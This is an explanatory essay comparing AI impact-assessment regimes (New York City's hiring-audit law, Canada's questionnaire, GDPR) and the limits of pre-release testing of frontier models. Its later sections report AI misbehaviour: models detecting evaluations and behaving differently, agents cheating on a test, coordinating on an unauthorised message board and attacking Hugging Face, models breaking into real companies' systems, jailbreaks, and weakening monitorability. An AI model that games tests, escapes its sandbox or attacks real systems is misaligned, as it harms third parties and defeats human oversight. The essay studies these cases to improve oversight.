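In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.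 DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. A small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

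DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train staff, handle complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to expect stronger enforcement, though DCI sells bias audits and so has a financial interest in that advice. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the agency's first priorities under its new commissioner were hidden fees and subscription traps. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders more research on how automated tools affect employees.

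### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire, and a recent version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Experts must review any system at Level II or above. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

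A high enough mitigation score reduces a department's risk score by 15%. That would move a system with 55% of the maximum risk score from Level III to Level II, where the final decision can be automatic. The department supplies the answers that determine the level, so it has some of the freedom that New York's employers have.

The department must publish the results on a government portal. In spring 2024, four years after the duty began, the portal had fewer than 20 assessments. Researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had by then identified about 300 uses of AI and automation across the federal government. Many of these didn't need an assessment, because they didn't affect decisions about people or were older than the rule. But as in New York, outsiders couldn't tell how many assessments were missing. A federal register published in November 2025 lists more than 400 AI systems,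 which makes it easier to ask about a particular one.

New York City has a similar weakness in governing its own AI. According to City & State (2026), a separate state audit found that city agencies report their own AI tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary.

### Data protection impact assessments

The GDPR requires an organisation to assess data processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Using software to screen job applicants will often qualify. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to advise, can extend this by six weeks, and can forbid the processing.

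An organisation can avoid the consultation by concluding that its measures are good enough. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so there is little systematic evidence on the quality of assessments. Most of what the public knows comes from disputes, which probably overrepresent bad assessments. In 2020, after a campaign group threatened to sue, the British government admitted that it had launched its Covid-19 contact tracing programme in England without the required assessment. The same year, an appeal court found that South Wales Police had not assessed the risks of facial recognition properly, as a closely related duty for police forces required.

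A regulator can also get a company to improve its risk assessment. In October 2023 Britain's data protection authority provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly the risks to children. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the authority closed the case in 2024, when the chatbot had been available to Snapchat users for about a year.

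| | New York City | Canada | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The department | The organisation |
| Who does the assessment | An independent auditor | The department, with expert review from Level II | The organisation |
| Where the results appear | The employer's website | A government portal | No duty to publish |
| Effect of a bad result | None under this law | More safeguards | Consultation if the remaining risk is high |
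| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | None | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What would make the duties harder to avoid

The three regimes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each feature matters. But the failures in New York suggest specific remedies. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both buyers of the screening software would then need an audit. A legislature that wants to keep exemptions could make companies register them, as the EU AI Act does, so that when an assessment is missing, someone can investigate the company's claim to be exempt.

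A public register would have saved Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours. It would also preserve old audits, which some employers replaced with new ones at the same web address. Canada's experience suggests that the register should list the systems as well as the assessments, because a list of assessments alone doesn't show how many were due.

The Comptroller found many more problems than DCWP did in the same documents, which is the best evidence for active inspection. New York already had the audits, the power to fine and a technology office to consult, so more transparency alone wouldn't have fixed the poor reviews. Inspectors also need to see the underlying data, since a table of ratios can be calculated from invented scores.

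Audit standards would make it harder to choose favourable data. They could specify which applicants to include, how to treat missing information and what makes an auditor independent. Groves and colleagues found auditors who disagreed about whether they could also advise the companies they audited, and in some early audits, one department of an employer audited another.

People affected by a system also need an effective way to complain. The GDPR lets them complain to an authority and go to court, and the British cases show that outside pressure can expose a missing or poor assessment. A rejected applicant in New York can complain too, but first has to learn that the employer used a tool and suspect that the law covers it.

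### Does this apply to frontier models?

A missing assessment should be much easier to notice for a frontier model. There are only a few large developers, their releases are public, and the state laws define the models they cover by computing power rather than by how much weight a user gives the output. If a developer covered by California's law releases a new frontier model without a report, journalists can see that within hours. People can still argue about which updates count as new models, and outsiders may not know about models used only inside a company.

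New York's problems with checking the quality of assessments are more relevant. An impact ratio is simple to calculate, since it is one percentage divided by another, yet auditors used doubtful data and the city missed most of the potential problems. An authority would find it much harder to judge whether a developer has properly tested a model for deception or for giving help with weapons, because there is no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio for these tests. But it could assign far more staff to each case, because it would supervise a handful of developers instead of thousands of employers.

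An employer in New York can avoid an audit by changing how it describes its hiring process. A frontier developer can't as easily claim that the law doesn't apply, but it may be able to choose an easier test.

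## What can tests before release not show?

Even the hardest test only shows what a model did under the conditions of that test. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can hack, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A law can force a developer to run the test, but a clean result still wouldn't prove that the model has no dangerous abilities or tendencies.

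### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a developer asks its chatbot 1,000 independent questions about medicines, and the chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose. Let *p* be the chance that it does so on any one question. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but the test is also compatible with about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

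The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer wrote 100 questions and reworded each ten times, it may have learned little more than it would have from 100 trials, and the bound would be closer to 3%. If its testers spelled every drug's name correctly, the bound doesn't apply to patients who misspell them.

### Effort, tools and updates

Results depend on how hard the tester tries. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models, but several hours in the next. A tester who stopped after an hour might have reported that the newer models' safeguards held.

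A test result can also go out of date when someone builds better tools around the model, which could happen a month after the assessment. techUK, a trade association, notes in its summary of AISI's first trends report that such tools, known as scaffolding, remain a key factor in advancing frontier AI. CFG adds that testers currently assume training ends before deployment, so results could gradually become obsolete for an agent that kept learning from its work.

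Developers often change a model after an early version has been tested. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, gave its view of the model's ability to do AI research on 23 September, and published that view on 9 November. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Anyone applying that judgement to the released model has to assume that later training made little difference.

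Test conditions can exaggerate a danger too. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards against helping with hacking to find out what it can do, so a high score doesn't mean an ordinary customer could get the same help.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In a test, UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

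That figure doesn't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of a test seemed to affect a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the other test results for the effect of this awareness.

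AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models recognised the test.

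Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour, even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. In replications of the AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

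### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

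Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This kind of safety is temporary because it weakens as models become more capable.

They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably produce the same result when the risk was higher.

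Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could have helped other developers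 move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take many of the reasons on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so more access didn't remove the uncertainty.

### Harm before anyone releases anything

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring its internal models' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work on the test in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days to get the cheating accepted. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

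The Decoder notes that OpenAI first reported that its agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt and two METR researchers then spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Hiding the answers more securely wouldn't have removed that motive.

A check at release would have come too late, because the agents did the damage during testing, while the developer was still gathering evidence for such a check. California's lawsuit over the break-in therefore concerns the testing.

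Anthropic, like OpenAI, had this problem. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had overlooked some transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. A developer can therefore decide on a release with an incomplete record of what happened in its tests.

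These incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The company cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### Assessing earlier

UK AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. It wants to develop better practices with companies but isn't asking for them to be compulsory.

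*Certified Safe* proposes that assessors examine a developer's plans before training, when there is nothing else to examine. CFG wants states to rule out the riskiest systems at this stage, possibly including agents that make long-term plans. It also calls for international cooperation to reduce the pressure to race. Stopping a project before training is the only way to avoid creating a dangerous model. But officials would have to act on predictions about abilities that nobody has measured, and could forbid useful, harmless models.

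An assessment before testing or internal use can be more concrete. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. An assessor could check for all three changes before a developer runs an agent with hacking skills, without having to determine whether the agent is aligned.

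Some developers already allow voluntary assessment of their internal use of AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents working inside their companies. A periodic check like this covers the models a company is using, whether or not it releases them. But developers can decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that one of Anthropic's frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Some proposed American laws would give developers less flexibility.

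### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Unlike a list of test scores, it requires the developer to explain why the scores justify the conclusion, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document METR reviewed, has much of this structure. For instance, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Among the limitations, it lists that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

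A well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on benchmarks. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore considers much of the talk of "verifying" safety premature. Publishing the evidence would at least let other researchers argue about it and work towards standards.

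How much a staged release adds depends on how common the failure is. If the medical chatbot's failure rate were 0.3%, the first 10,000 uses would produce about 30 dangerous answers. That would be enough to reveal the problem before a million uses produced 3,000, provided someone recognised the answers as dangerous. Anthropic stages access by customer. It released Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

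Monitoring after release can catch failures too rare for any test to find, and those caused by new tools or new kinds of users. For agents, this often means having another AI model review what they do and block harmful actions. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitoring may therefore become less reliable as developers come to depend on it more. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. This would help prevent similar incidents, but only after one has already happened.

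### Does weak evidence favour liability or refusal?

One response to these limits is to rely less on approval and more on liability. An employer may take a certificate as proof that hiring software is fair, and officials who have approved a model may stop looking for faults. Liability gives the developer a reason to keep looking for faults, because passing a test doesn't reduce what it owes for any harm.

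This argument is strong for the medical chatbot. If each of 3,000 dangerous answers cost a patient $1,000, the developer would owe $3 million if everyone sued and won. A frontier developer could easily pay that, and would probably spend money to avoid it. The argument is much weaker for a single $55 billion failure, which the developer couldn't pay for and which may be the first sign that anything was wrong. Courts would also face some of the same gaps in evidence. If nobody knows how to test for a tendency, it is hard to prove afterwards that a careful developer would have found it.

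False assurance comes partly from how people describe results. "No more than about 3,000 failures in a million uses" is more accurate and less comforting than "passed". A legislature could also bar developers from using approval as a defence in court, so that they would still have to pay for faults the assessor missed.

The opposite response is to give the developer the burden of proof, so that weak evidence counts against release. If the law allowed at most one dangerous answer in 100,000, a developer with 1,000 clean trials would have to keep testing, because it would need about 300,000 to show that it met the limit.

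How strict an assessment before release is depends on how sure the authority has to be that a model is safe. By Jurkovic and colleagues' assessment, Anthropic's July models would probably have passed if the authority had relied on a best guess about the risk, but would have failed if Anthropic had needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Perhaps no developer can currently meet the second standard, so applying it to every frontier model could amount to a ban.

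The second standard is easier to justify when a failure would be enormous and irreversible. For smaller harms that people notice quickly, a staged release backed by liability loses less. But a strict standard at release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. To do that, the developer would have needed to show before the evaluation that its agents couldn't get out of the test environment. Engineers can check this much more readily than a model's intentions.
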